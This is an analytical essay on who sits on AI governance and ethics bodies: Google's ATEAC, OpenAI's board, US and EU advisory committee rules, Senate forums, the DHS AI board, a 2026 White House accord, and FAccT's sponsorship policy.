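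According to The Verge, some employees defended the appointment as a way to bring more views into the discussion, or at least as a shrewd move while politicians of both parties were pressuring technology companies. In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) wrote that she had taken the invitation as a sign that Google wanted to treat a wide range of viewpoints fairly, given reports that its search results were biased against conservatives. She denied being a bigot and wrote of her "absolute unconditional acceptance of every member of the human family". She added that other members had lost the chance to question her about any contradiction between that acceptance and her policies.

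Much of this disagreement is about the purpose of a council seat. If a seat is mainly a source of information, a company whose products reach people of every political outlook has good reason to hear from a prominent conservative, even one whom many of its staff find objectionable. But trans employees had good reason to resent the appointment if a seat is an honour. Google treated the seats as both, since it wanted blunt criticism from the members and also said in its announcement that it was "honored" to present them.

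The petitioners wanted "representatives from vulnerable communities" at the centre of decision-making, a demand for input legitimacy and partly for descriptive representation. James's case shows how little shared traits may reveal about a person's opinions. She is a black woman who, at 12, was one of two dozen black children to integrate a white school in Richmond, Virginia. Her appointment made the council more representative of Americans by sex and race, but many of the employees who cared most about representation wanted her removed.

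Gibbens was closer to the technology than James or Burns, since her graduate research covered drones and touched on machine learning. Critics objected instead to her line of business, because a drone contract had caused the employee revolt that led to the AI principles. MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019) called the choice tone deaf. A company that works for the armed forces does have a commercial interest in how permissive the rules on military AI are, but someone with that background would also know what such work involves.

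Critics objected that the council had too little power, a complaint that would have applied whoever its members were. When Walker announced the council, he said that it could not veto projects, although he hoped that its reports would "help keep us honest". Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted in Strategic Finance's *THE "DON'T BE EVIL" COMPANY*, called a seat "an unpaid, toothless position". Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights organisation, told MIT Technology Review that such a group must have the authority to say no to projects. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could change the course of research or product development.

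Bryson confirms that Google never intended to give the council executive control, but she does not think this made it useless. She believes that members would have tested the face recognition policy well and might even have agreed on what to do about it. The council never met, so it is hard to say who was right. Even without a veto, members could have embarrassed Google by taking their advice to the press, but Google would have decided what went into the official summary.

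Meeting one of these complaints could have made another worse. If Google had replaced James with a computer scientist who held the same views, the council would have had more expertise, but Google would probably have faced the same petition. Removing her would have satisfied the petitioners but left the council just as weak. Giving the council a veto, as Gregory wanted, would have made her seat much more influential, which the petitioners would have strongly opposed.

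Better procedure might have helped a little with all three. Raicu and Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, criticised the lack of published criteria. Google was also slow to tell members who else was on the council. Bryson recalls an email that "finally revealed" the other names, which she did not look up until just before a meeting. Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity organisation Project Include, said it was a huge mistake not to tell the whole group. Unlike some government committees, a private company has no legal duty to balance its advisers' viewpoints, so Google could have set whatever criteria it liked and defended them. Publishing the criteria would not have changed many minds about James, but it could have started the argument before Google committed itself to eight names.

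### OpenAI's new directors

A company's board of directors has legal powers that an advisory council lacks. It can dismiss the chief executive and must approve the largest decisions, and its members have legal duties that advisers do not. Google's managers could end ATEAC by adding a note to a blog post, but a chief executive cannot abolish a board that way.

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, used its main power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI had started in 2015 as a non-profit, and the non-profit's board controlled the business. Within five days the directors had agreed to take Altman back, after investors objected and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The directors' legal authority did not help them much once nearly all the staff were prepared to go. Google's employees had also defeated their company over its ethics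 council, although it took a far smaller share of them.

Most of the directors lost their seats in the settlement. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the board, as did both of its women, including the AI policy researcher Helen Toner. The new board began with three men: Bret Taylor, its chair and a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Larry Summers, an economist and former US treasury secretary; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora and was the only director to stay on. Critics correctly complained that the board was all male and had little expertise in AI safety or ethics.

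OpenAI dealt with the first criticism in March 2024. NTD reported that Altman was returning to the board and that three women were joining it: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former president of Sony Entertainment; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. All three women had run large organisations, but none was a specialist in AI safety.

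In 2024 OpenAI's board added Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who researches the safety of machine-learning systems. When the infrastructure investor Adebayo Ogunlesi joined in January 2025, OpenAI described the board as having depth in "technical, AI safety, cybersecurity, regulatory, economic, nonprofit and governance domains". The list is accurate, but Kolter provided almost all of the board's AI safety expertise at the time.

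Summers and Simo have since left. Then in July 2026 the board gained two bankers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. The OpenAI Foundation emphasised their experience of leading global institutions through technological change. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked the appointments to a possible stock market listing in 2027. Paul Christiano joined in September. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models on people's judgements of their answers, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests.

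| Date | Directors | Women | AI safety researchers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| November 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| March 2024 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| June 2026 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| September 2026 | 11 | 2 | 2 |

The last row adds the three newest directors to the eight whom OpenAI listed in June, and assumes that nobody has left. The share of women rose from zero to 43% and then fell to 18%, about half the share on Google's council. The number of safety researchers went up over the same period. The board would therefore seem to have got worse since 2024 if judged only by its sex ratio, but better if judged only by its safety expertise. OpenAI has not really answered one part of the second criticism, since none of the eleven directors is known mainly for work on AI ethics.

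### Who votes on what

The table doesn't show how much power each director has. Since October 2025 OpenAI has had two boards, one for the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and one for OpenAI Group, the company that the Foundation controls. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. All the directors except Kolter and Christiano sit on both boards. Those two belong to the Foundation's board and attend the company's as observers without a vote.

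So the two safety researchers are the two directors who cannot vote on the company's board. This is probably less bad than it looks, because Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI, and Christiano is a member. The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). That is close to the power that Gregory wanted Google's council to have. It may well matter more than two votes out of eleven on a board with many commercial matters to discuss. A director with no seat on the company's board also has less reason to worry about its share price.

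The Foundation's power to replace the company's directors is weaker than it sounds, because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board and would mostly be replacing themselves. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports that this overlap worries groups that monitor the AI industry. It could make a conflict between the charity's mission and the company's profits less likely to become public, because largely the same people would be on both sides.

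Christiano has about as strong a claim to contributory expertise in AI safety as anyone, but he also has relevant ties to OpenAI and the US government. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and he still advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates the most capable models. The OpenAI Foundation disclosed that, in his government role, he would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This deals with the conflict of interest, but the government loses his help in evaluating any company's models.

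In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". On that view, his presence on the board should not reassure anyone much until the committee does something outsiders can check.

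### An experiment on all-male panels

The complaint that OpenAI's board was all male assumes that the sex of its members matters to outsiders. *All Male Panels?* (2019), by the political scientists Amanda Clayton, Diana O'Brien and Jennifer Piscopo, tested a similar idea using survey experiments on a nationally representative sample of Americans. Participants read about a legislative committee reviewing policy on sexual harassment. The committee was either all male or half women, and it either strengthened or weakened the penalties. The researchers assigned these versions at random, so they could separate the effect of the committee's membership from the effect of its decision. They also ran a version on animal welfare, an issue that does not concern women in particular.

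When the committee weakened the penalties, participants thought better of the decision if half its members were women. This effect seemed stronger among men, whose views on women's rights tended to be less settled, but Clayton and her colleagues call the evidence for this only suggestive. When the committee strengthened the penalties, its membership made little difference to whether participants thought the decision was right.

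Participants considered the process fairer when the committee was balanced, and they were more inclined to trust it and accept the outcome. This was true for both decisions and both issues.

Kristen Kao, Ellen Lust, Marwa Shalaby and Chagai Weiss ran a similar experiment in Jordan, Morocco and Tunisia, published in 2024 as *Female Representation and Legitimacy*. Women's presence on a committee again made both its procedure and its decisions seem more legitimate. The American result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to American politics, although neither study involved a company.

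For OpenAI, these results suggest that the public would have trusted a balanced board somewhat more than the three-man board of November 2023. They do not show how much more, because people expect legislators to represent them and may expect less of that from directors. Clayton and her colleagues compared committees with no women to committees that were half women, so their results do not show whether two women out of eleven would count as balanced, token or neither. Participants did not have to choose between a balanced group and a more expert one, as a company may think it must. A decision to release an AI model rarely has an obvious effect on women's rights, so the findings about procedure are probably a better guide than those about harassment penalties.

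The experiments measured what people thought of a committee, not whether it decided well. Participants judged the same decision to weaken harassment penalties more favorably when women had helped make it. A company could exploit this by appointing a gender-balanced board and then doing what it had always intended. The women on such a board might change its decisions, but the experiments could not detect that because the researchers wrote the decisions in advance.

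## Advisory bodies in Brussels and Washington, and the legal duty of balance

Google could invite anyone it liked onto its ethics council, but governments have less freedom, at least on paper. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 requires many of the committees that advise the president or federal agencies to be "fairly balanced". The European Commission, the EU's executive, also has rules that call for balance in the expert groups that advise it. Neither FACA nor the Commission's rules set a maximum number of company representatives. American judges have nevertheless stopped committees for lacking balance, while the Commission largely enforces its own rules.

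### Fair balance in American law

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) applies if the president or an agency sets up or controls a group to get advice, and at least one member is not a federal employee. In *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a Congressional Research Service report, Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) count 1,021 such committees in fiscal year 2023.

The Act requires a committee to be balanced in its members' points of view and in the functions it has to perform. A panel on crash tests could include carmakers, insurers and victims' families and still fail the second requirement if none of them understood crash tests. The Act also requires safeguards against undue influence, both by special interests and by the official who appoints the members. Committees must announce their meetings in advance, normally open them to the public, and make their records available.

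Members' disclosure duties depend on their legal category. "Special government employees" serve for up to 130 days a year and must use their own best judgement. Federal conflict-of-interest law applies to them, and most report their finances to the agency, though usually not to the public. "Representatives" speak for an industry, a union or some other group, and are exempt from most of these rules because agencies invite them for their bias. An agency can therefore reduce what a company's employee has to disclose by appointing that person as a representative.

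FACA does not cover groups that advise Congress, committees made up entirely of federal employees, or committees that the National Academy of Sciences creates. The regulations also exempt groups that the executive branch does not manage or control, and groups that meet only to exchange information or give individual advice. Subcommittees that report to a parent committee and not directly to the government are also exempt, so an agency can have the detailed work done in private.

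Outsiders have to sue if an agency chooses an unbalanced committee, because no regulator punishes it. The government usually replies that judges have no standard for measuring balance. A federal appeals court in California accepted that argument in 2008, in a case about trade committees. Other courts have rejected it, including the US District Court for the District of Columbia in *NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund, Inc. v. Barr* (2020), a case about a presidential commission on policing. All 18 commissioners were current or former law enforcement officials, although the memo setting up the commission had stressed the need to hear from civil rights groups and defence lawyers. The government barely argued that this was balanced. The judge halted the commission's work and barred it from publishing anything until it complied with the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

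The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines to the US government, is a harder case. In 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., replaced all 17 members. His appointees had advanced degrees, and many were distinguished in their fields. But in March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy found that, even on a generous reading, only six of the 15 members then serving had meaningful experience with vaccines. The others included a psychiatrist and a transplant surgeon. Murphy reasoned that people without expertise in vaccines cannot represent the range of opinion among vaccine experts. He also treated the selection process as evidence, because choosing members had historically taken about two years and Kennedy had taken less than four months.

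Under this ruling, balance includes expertise, which is defined by the committee's task. By the same reasoning, if a panel on testing language models lacked people who understand such tests, adding eminent computer scientists from other specialisms would not make it balanced.

Murphy blocked 13 appointees from serving, and the government appealed against that part of his order. According to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026), the chief appeals judge, David Barron, complained at the hearing in October that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block them. By then the committee had cancelled two meetings and lacked the quorum to make recommendations. Blocking an unbalanced committee can leave nobody to give the advice, because a court can't easily supply a balanced replacement.

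In the best-known FACA case on AI, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit, sued the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence for meeting in private. Congress had created the 15-member commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. In *EPIC v AI Commission* (2020), Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that one body could be subject both to FACA and to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request existing government documents. FACA applied because the members were not federal employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open* (2020). EPIC (2020) announced that the first public plenary would take place that July, more than a year after the commission began work.

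Nobody asked the court whether the commission was balanced. Its members included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which sell cloud computing to the government. They knew the technology well, but their employers stood to gain if the government bought more of it.

Future challengers may find it harder to contest a committee's balance. Until December 2025, agencies had to write a plan for each committee they set up at their own discretion, explaining which viewpoints it needed and how they would find candidates. The General Services Administration's *Preparing Membership Balance Plans* gave instructions for writing one. The General Services Administration then changed its regulations and dropped the requirement. The Act still requires balance, but without a plan, challengers have less to compare the members with. Murphy relied partly on the vaccine committee's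 old plan to show how far Kennedy had departed from it.

### The Commission's expert groups

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30.5.2016 establishing horizontal rules* (2016) sets the European rules, which are more detailed than FACA about how to find members. The Commission must normally publish a call for applications, with its selection criteria, and leave it open for at least four weeks. It can skip the call in urgent cases. It can also skip the call when it decides one is unsuitable, but it must then still publish objective criteria.

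The wording on balance is weaker. Departments must "aim at ensuring, as far as possible" expertise, geographical balance and a balanced representation of know-how and interests, taking into account who applied. A group dominated by companies could therefore comply if forty companies and three charities applied. Only the gender aim is numerical, at least 40% of each sex in the medium term.

People who join in a personal capacity must declare their interests, and the Commission publishes the declarations. Those who represent a company or a shared interest do not have to, because the Commission considers their interest already declared. That is reasonable up to a point, but readers can see only that a member works for Google, not whether she also owns shares in a supplier. Officials who find that an applicant has a conflict of interest can reject the person, restrict what they do, or appoint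 them as the representative of an interest, which at least stops the Commission from presenting a lobbyist as an independent expert.

| | FACA | Commission rules of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | A legal requirement, in viewpoints and functions | An aim, "as far as possible" |
| Finding members | Each agency's own process | Usually an open call |
| Declaring interests | Mostly to the agency, with representatives largely exempt | In public, with representatives exempt |
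| Meetings | Normally open | Closed unless the group and the Commission agree to open them |
| Outside enforcement | Lawsuits | Mainly complaints to the Ombudsman |
| Examples of exempt bodies | Groups advising Congress | One-off meetings and conferences |

The European Ombudsman investigates poor administration by EU institutions but cannot force them to change. After a long inquiry into expert groups, it made suggestions about balance, calls for applications and conflicts of interest, but its two formal recommendations were both about transparency. It wanted the public to be able to follow a group's discussions and find out whose views had influenced the Commission. The 2016 rules accordingly require "meaningful and complete" minutes. They also let members who lose a vote attach their reasons to the group's report, a right that FACA does not include.

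Monitoring all this is a large job, since the European Commission counted about 660 expert groups and 460 sub-groups in a reply to the Ombudsman. In *The Commission's new rules on Expert Groups* (2016), Corporate Europe Observatory found two improvements but complained that the rules did nothing to stop big business dominating the groups. The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so one would expect it to be critical, but the rules do set no limit on the share of seats companies may hold.

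### Fifty-two experts and the red lines

In 2018 the Commission used an open call to choose the members of its High-Level Expert Group on AI, which was to write ethics guidelines and then recommend policies. Going by the affiliations printed in the guidelines, about 24 of the 52 members came from companies, investment firms or business associations. They included employees of Google, IBM, SAP and Airbus. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former president of Nokia. About 17 members came from universities and research institutes. Seven represented civil society, including consumer groups, a trade union confederation and an organisation for blind people. Three worked for or advised public bodies, and one was an independent consultant. About 22 members were women, just enough to meet the 40% aim.

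Whether this was balanced depends on how one counts the academics. The two sides were about equal if the academics were a counterweight to business, but if they were there only for their knowledge, business outnumbered civil society by more than three to one.

One of the academics was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who represented the European University Association. In April 2019, as the Commission published the guidelines, Metzinger, in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, accused the group of giving industry ethical cover. He complained that it had only four ethicists, much as critics of Google's council complained that it had one philosopher. (Luciano Floridi was on both.)

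Metzinger's main evidence was what happened to the "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. The group had asked him to draft them with Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert at the online retailer Zalando. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and AI that people could no longer understand or control. According to Metzinger, Ala-Pietilä gently asked whether they could drop the phrase "non-negotiable". Many industry representatives and others who wanted a more positive document then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" as well. The published text had a section on "critical concerns" instead. He wrote that three of the items were gone and the rest were weaker.

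He had made a similar complaint before publication. In slides for an event at the European Parliament on 19 March, Metzinger (2019) wrote that no non-negotiable red lines remained and that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated".

Anyone can check that the guidelines express concern about citizen scoring without ruling it out, but it is harder to establish who was responsible. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, confirms that he and Metzinger worked on passages that did not reach the final version, and he agrees about "ethical white-washing". But Haggstrom was not a member of the group, and as Metzinger's collaborator he is not a very independent witness. Bergmann, who helped draft the red lines, also worked for a company, so the group cannot have divided neatly into ethicists and industry.

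In the extract published as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger calls the guidelines a compromise he is "not proud" of, but still the best in the world on the subject. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports that he said much the same.

Other members drew different conclusions. Floridi wrote in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that the guidelines provided a clear benchmark for judging whether people were developing AI responsibly. The digital rights organization Access Now, which also had a member in the group, argued that the EU had done enough on ethics and should turn to human rights law. The guidelines state that the members support the overall framework but do not necessarily agree with every sentence.

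Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna and another of the four ethicists, did side with Metzinger, but mostly on a different question. In 2020 they wrote together about the Commission's White Paper on AI, its first outline of a future law. *Und was ist mit der Ethik?* ran under a headline asking whether the ethicists had been a fig leaf. In the English version, Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, they reported disappointment among many members of the group and accused the Commission of failing to listen to its own experts. If they are right, a better balance in the group would not have helped much, because the Commission was free to ignore whatever the group produced.

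Some of the red lines returned in June 2019, when the same group, with the same large share of company members, recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals. The EU's AI Act of 2024 then prohibited several uses of AI, including social scoring, and these bans took effect in February 2025. The Act does not ban autonomous weapons, because it does not apply to military uses, nor does it ban AI that people cannot understand. Industry may have won the argument over wording in 2019, but elected politicians reopened part of it when they wrote the law.

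### Separate seats for experts and interests

The AI Act also sets up two advisory bodies, which divide roles that the expert group had combined. Members of one of them, the scientific panel, need up-to-date scientific or technical knowledge, must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or models, and must publicly declare their interests. Their main job is to help the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most capable models, and they can formally alert it to a model they think poses a serious risk across the EU. The Commission allows the panel up to 60 members and opened a call for applications in June 2025.

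The advisory forum represents interests and must include industry, start-ups, smaller businesses, civil society and academia. It must balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, on the commercial side, smaller and larger firms. This requirement is much more specific than "fairly balanced", though it gives no numbers. The Commission counts advisory bodies created by EU law among its expert groups, so its 2016 rules on registers and minutes should fill some of the gaps.

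This arrangement is close to what Collins and Evans would want, since it separates the rights of experts from those of stakeholders. A Google engineer can no longer speak as a neutral expert in a meeting where Google's interests are at stake. But the panel also loses some experts. Ana, the hypothetical engineer who trains language models at a large developer, would have to resign to join it, and after a few years on it she would know less about the newest models.

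Some people affected by AI may still have no seat in either body. *Regulating AI without the people* (Alrawi, 2025) describes Franciska Manuputty, a single mother in the Netherlands. After using an algorithm, the tax authorities falsely accused her of childcare benefit fraud and ordered her to repay €30,000. Alrawi argues that industry lobbies and technical experts shaped the AI Act while people like her had little influence. He wants governments to hold citizens' assemblies and town halls before they adopt national AI plans, and to make a particular effort to reach migrants and people on low incomes.

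His account of the law's origins is one-sided, because he says little about the bans, several of which civil society groups had campaigned for. But his proposal addresses a real weakness in both the European and the American rules, which balance organised groups against one another. Manuputty could hardly have applied to an expert group as a victim of an algorithm, and a rights organisation that spoke for her would have had many other priorities.

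### The Senate's closed forums

FACA does not bind Congress, so in 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, could invite whomever he wanted to his AI Insight Forums. He and three colleagues from both parties held nine forums between September and December, with more than 150 guests in total, to educate senators before they wrote any laws on AI.

The first meeting had 22 guests. About half were current or former heads of technology companies, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Bill Gates. Three led unions, at least two led civil rights organisations, and one ran the film studios' trade association. A few researchers and advocates also attended, such as Deborah Raji and Rumman Chowdhury, who specialise in finding faults in AI systems. Newspapers mostly photographed the billionaires, but Raji and Chowdhury had a better claim to be there than several of them, judging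 by hands-on experience.

The public and the press could not attend, and senators could not question the guests aloud. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected that this let technology billionaires lobby the Senate in private. Josh Hawley, a Republican, refused to go, and asked why Congress would take advice from monopolists on how to regulate them. Their complaints concerned both the guest list and the secrecy, and a public meeting would have resolved only the secrecy.

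Schumer answered that senators and guests would speak more frankly without cameras, and that the ordinary committees would go on holding public hearings. He had a point, because at public hearings each senator typically gets five minutes and often uses much of it to make a speech. Musk also sat with the head of the country's largest union federation for several hours at the closed forum, which seldom happens at a hearing. But the need for frankness does not explain why senators could not ask questions. Schumer's office published written statements from guests, which made the process somewhat more transparent, although prepared statements are likely to be less frank than the discussion itself.

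In May 2024 the four senators published a "roadmap" for AI policy. It called for spending at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research and development, a figure that came from Schmidt's national security commission. A coalition of civil society groups replied with a "shadow report", which argued that the senators had given industry money and postponed the rules. The unions and rights groups had attended the senators' meetings, but the roadmap seems to give them little that the companies did not want. Perhaps the companies had more influence, or perhaps the senators could agree across party lines on little besides research spending.

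### The Homeland Security board

A few weeks before the roadmap came out, the Department of Homeland Security announced the 22 members of its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which would advise on AI in power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden had directed the department to create the board. The order relied on a section of the Homeland Security Act that lets the secretary exempt an advisory committee from FACA, including its duty of balance, if the secretary thinks it necessary and publishes a notice of the committee's purpose and members.

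Thirteen of the members ran companies. They included Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, as well as the chief executives of an airline, an oil company and an arms manufacturer. Five came from civil rights groups, other non-profits and a think tank. The rest were three public officials and one academic, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.

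| Members from | EU expert group, 2018 | Homeland Security board, 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Business | 24 (46%) | 13 (59%) |
| Universities and research institutes | 17 (33%) | 1 (5%) |
| Civil society and think tanks | 7 (13%) | 5 (23%) |
| Public bodies | 3 (6%) | 3 (14%) |
| Independent consultants | 1 (2%) | 0 |

The American board had larger shares of both business and civil society members than the European group, but it had few independent technical experts. Li and Chowdhury, both members, could have challenged a claim about how a model works, but most of the others who knew the technology well ran companies that sold it. The board had no union leader, although its work concerned, among other things, the people who operate power stations and airports.

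The homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, said he had deliberately left out social media companies, which explains the absence of Musk and Zuckerberg. He wanted people who could put the board's advice into practice. A chief executive may be more useful for this than an engineer, who cannot order an airline to change its software. In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, setting out what cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators and others should each do to keep such systems safe.

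On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, and the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including this board. Google had taken nine days to get rid of its council. Having powerful members did not protect the board, and they had no obvious reason to fight for it, since they could reach the new president in other ways.

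### Who was at the table for the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 many of the same executives met Trump at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes them crowded around a single table. Six signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Pichai, Amodei, Huang, Zuckerberg, Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names guests who did not sign, including Nadella, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chip company AMD, and two executives from Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments. All the guests it names were from technology companies. They did not include Maya Wiley, the civil rights leader who had been at Schumer's first forum and on the Homeland Security board.

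*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors ensure that problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), it has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they should apply.

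The case for such a short guest list is that only these companies could make promises about their own conduct. A union leader, for example, could not have committed Google to anything. But by that argument, Microsoft and Amazon should also have been signatories, since they develop large models too. People outside the companies also have a strong interest in how the auditing works. An independent auditor might have asked who would pay for the audits and whether anyone would publish the results.

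FACA probably did not apply to the meeting, because signing a promise is not giving the government collective advice. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards. If they run those meetings themselves, the Act will not cover the meetings either, even if the government later relies heavily on the results.

Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not name any members. If he creates one to advise him and includes anyone from outside the federal government, FACA would normally require it to be fairly balanced. A committee of ten of his lunch guests would be open to the same kind of lawsuit as the policing commission.

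## The FAccT conference and the question of sponsorship

Academic conferences on AI usually fill their programmes through an open call. At the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), anyone may submit a paper, and reviewers judge it without seeing the authors' names. But much of the money for the hall, the livestream and the students' flights comes from companies whose products the speakers criticise.

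FAccT is the main academic conference on these subjects in computing. It grew out of workshops that began in 2014 and became a conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a learned society, in 2018. According to ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens to Shape the Future* (2025), more than 500 people were due to attend that year's meeting, which had 217 peer-reviewed papers.

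### The suspension of Google

Timnit Gebru, a co-founder of FAccT, co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020. She said Google fired her for refusing to retract a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. Google said she had resigned, and its head of AI said the paper ignored too much relevant research. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a petition supporting her, according to Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit*. In February 2021 Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, who had defended her publicly. It accused Mitchell of taking confidential documents and other employees' private data.

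About a week later FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship. Michael Ekstrand, one of the two sponsorship chairs, said the executive committee had decided that Google's sponsorship in 2021 would not be in the community's best interests. VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship* pointed out that the conference kept DeepMind as a sponsor, which Google's parent company also owned. FAccT accepted Gebru's disputed paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, at about the same time, so Google's sponsorship had evidently not kept it off the programme.

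Ekstrand called the suspension a pause and said that Google would be "on equal footing" with other applicants the next year. In a joint statement that May, the organisers of Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) condemned the dismissals and raised concerns about continuing to accept sponsorship from Google Research.

The FAccT steering committee voted down Google and Meta as sponsors for 2022 but accepted DeepMind, according to *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023), a study commissioned by the conference's executive committee. Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that the steering committee might be rejecting whichever companies had recently been in the news while accepting others that were much the same.

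By 2025 Meta and Google DeepMind were on ACM's list of sponsors, along with Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and TikTok. Google had merged DeepMind with its other main AI research team in 2023, so FAccT was again taking money from the company it had suspended. A top-level sponsorship cost $75,000, a small sum for Google. The suspension probably embarrassed Google more than it hurt the company financially, and it did not lead to a lasting break between FAccT and large technology companies.

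### The rules then and now

In 2021, FAccT's *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support* already gave sponsors no say over papers, speakers or awards, and did not let them specify how the conference spent their money. But one of the two people in charge of finding sponsors worked for Google. FAccT's present *Sponsorship Policy* gives more detail on how the conference chooses sponsors and what it discloses.

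| | 2021 | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' say over content | None | None |
| Use of the money | General fund only | General fund only |
| Challenging a sponsor | No published procedure | Two objections from the steering committee lead to a vote |
| Budget | No promise to share it | Shared at the conference's town hall and on its Slack channel |
| Sponsors' own events | A request not to use the list of attendees for exclusive parties | The same request, and no support for recruitment or promotional events |
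| Endorsement | No disclaimer | Accepting money does not imply endorsement |

The interim rules in FAccT's *Sponsorship Benefits* required a vote on every new sponsor for 2022. The current policy requires a vote only if at least two members object, but this check now happens before anyone approaches the company.

The voting procedure favours acceptance. The steering committee rejects a sponsor only if more than half its members vote and a majority of the non-blank votes are against. With the 72 members it had in 2023, rejection would have required at least 37 votes, with 19 against if none were blank. If too few members vote, the executive committee decides, and it also accepts the sponsor unless a majority is opposed.

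Solon Barocas and Mireille Hildebrandt found that 18 of the 72 had ties to companies that often sponsored the conference. Seven of them, including Barocas himself, had ties to Microsoft, and the review acknowledges his conflict of interest. Barocas and Hildebrandt recommended that members should not vote on a sponsor that employs or funds them, or on its direct competitors. They also wanted the conference to publish how much each sponsor gave. The current policy includes their disclaimer about endorsement, but it does not mention recusal or commit the conference to publishing a figure for each sponsor.

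Barocas and Hildebrandt write that rejecting a sponsor signals that its conduct is illegitimate, but that accepting one does not make its conduct legitimate. This disclaimer may not achieve much, because if the committee sometimes turns companies away for bad conduct, people will reasonably assume that it found nothing too objectionable about the others.

They also decided against detailed criteria for rejecting sponsors, partly because companies could argue over the wording and claim approval if they passed. They suggested that the conference's chairs make the first decision, guided by its broad aims, and that committee members be able to object. This is more workable than investigating every company's human rights record, but it could easily lead to the kind of inconsistency that worried them in 2022.

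### What the money pays for

FAccT spent $786,500 on its 2022 conference. Sponsors contributed $365,000, or 46% of that, and registration fees brought in $187,000. Most of the rest came from a one-off ACM fund of $223,000. Companies provided 71% of the sponsorship and foundations 29%. DeepMind, Amazon, Sony AI and the foundation Luminate each gave $75,000.

Barocas and Hildebrandt estimated that the essentials, such as the venue and the livestream, cost $386,500. The items they list add up to $336,500, and the $50,000 difference equals the budget for invited speakers. Without sponsors or the ACM fund, registration income would have had to rise by 80% to cover the listed items, or slightly more than double to cover invited speakers too.

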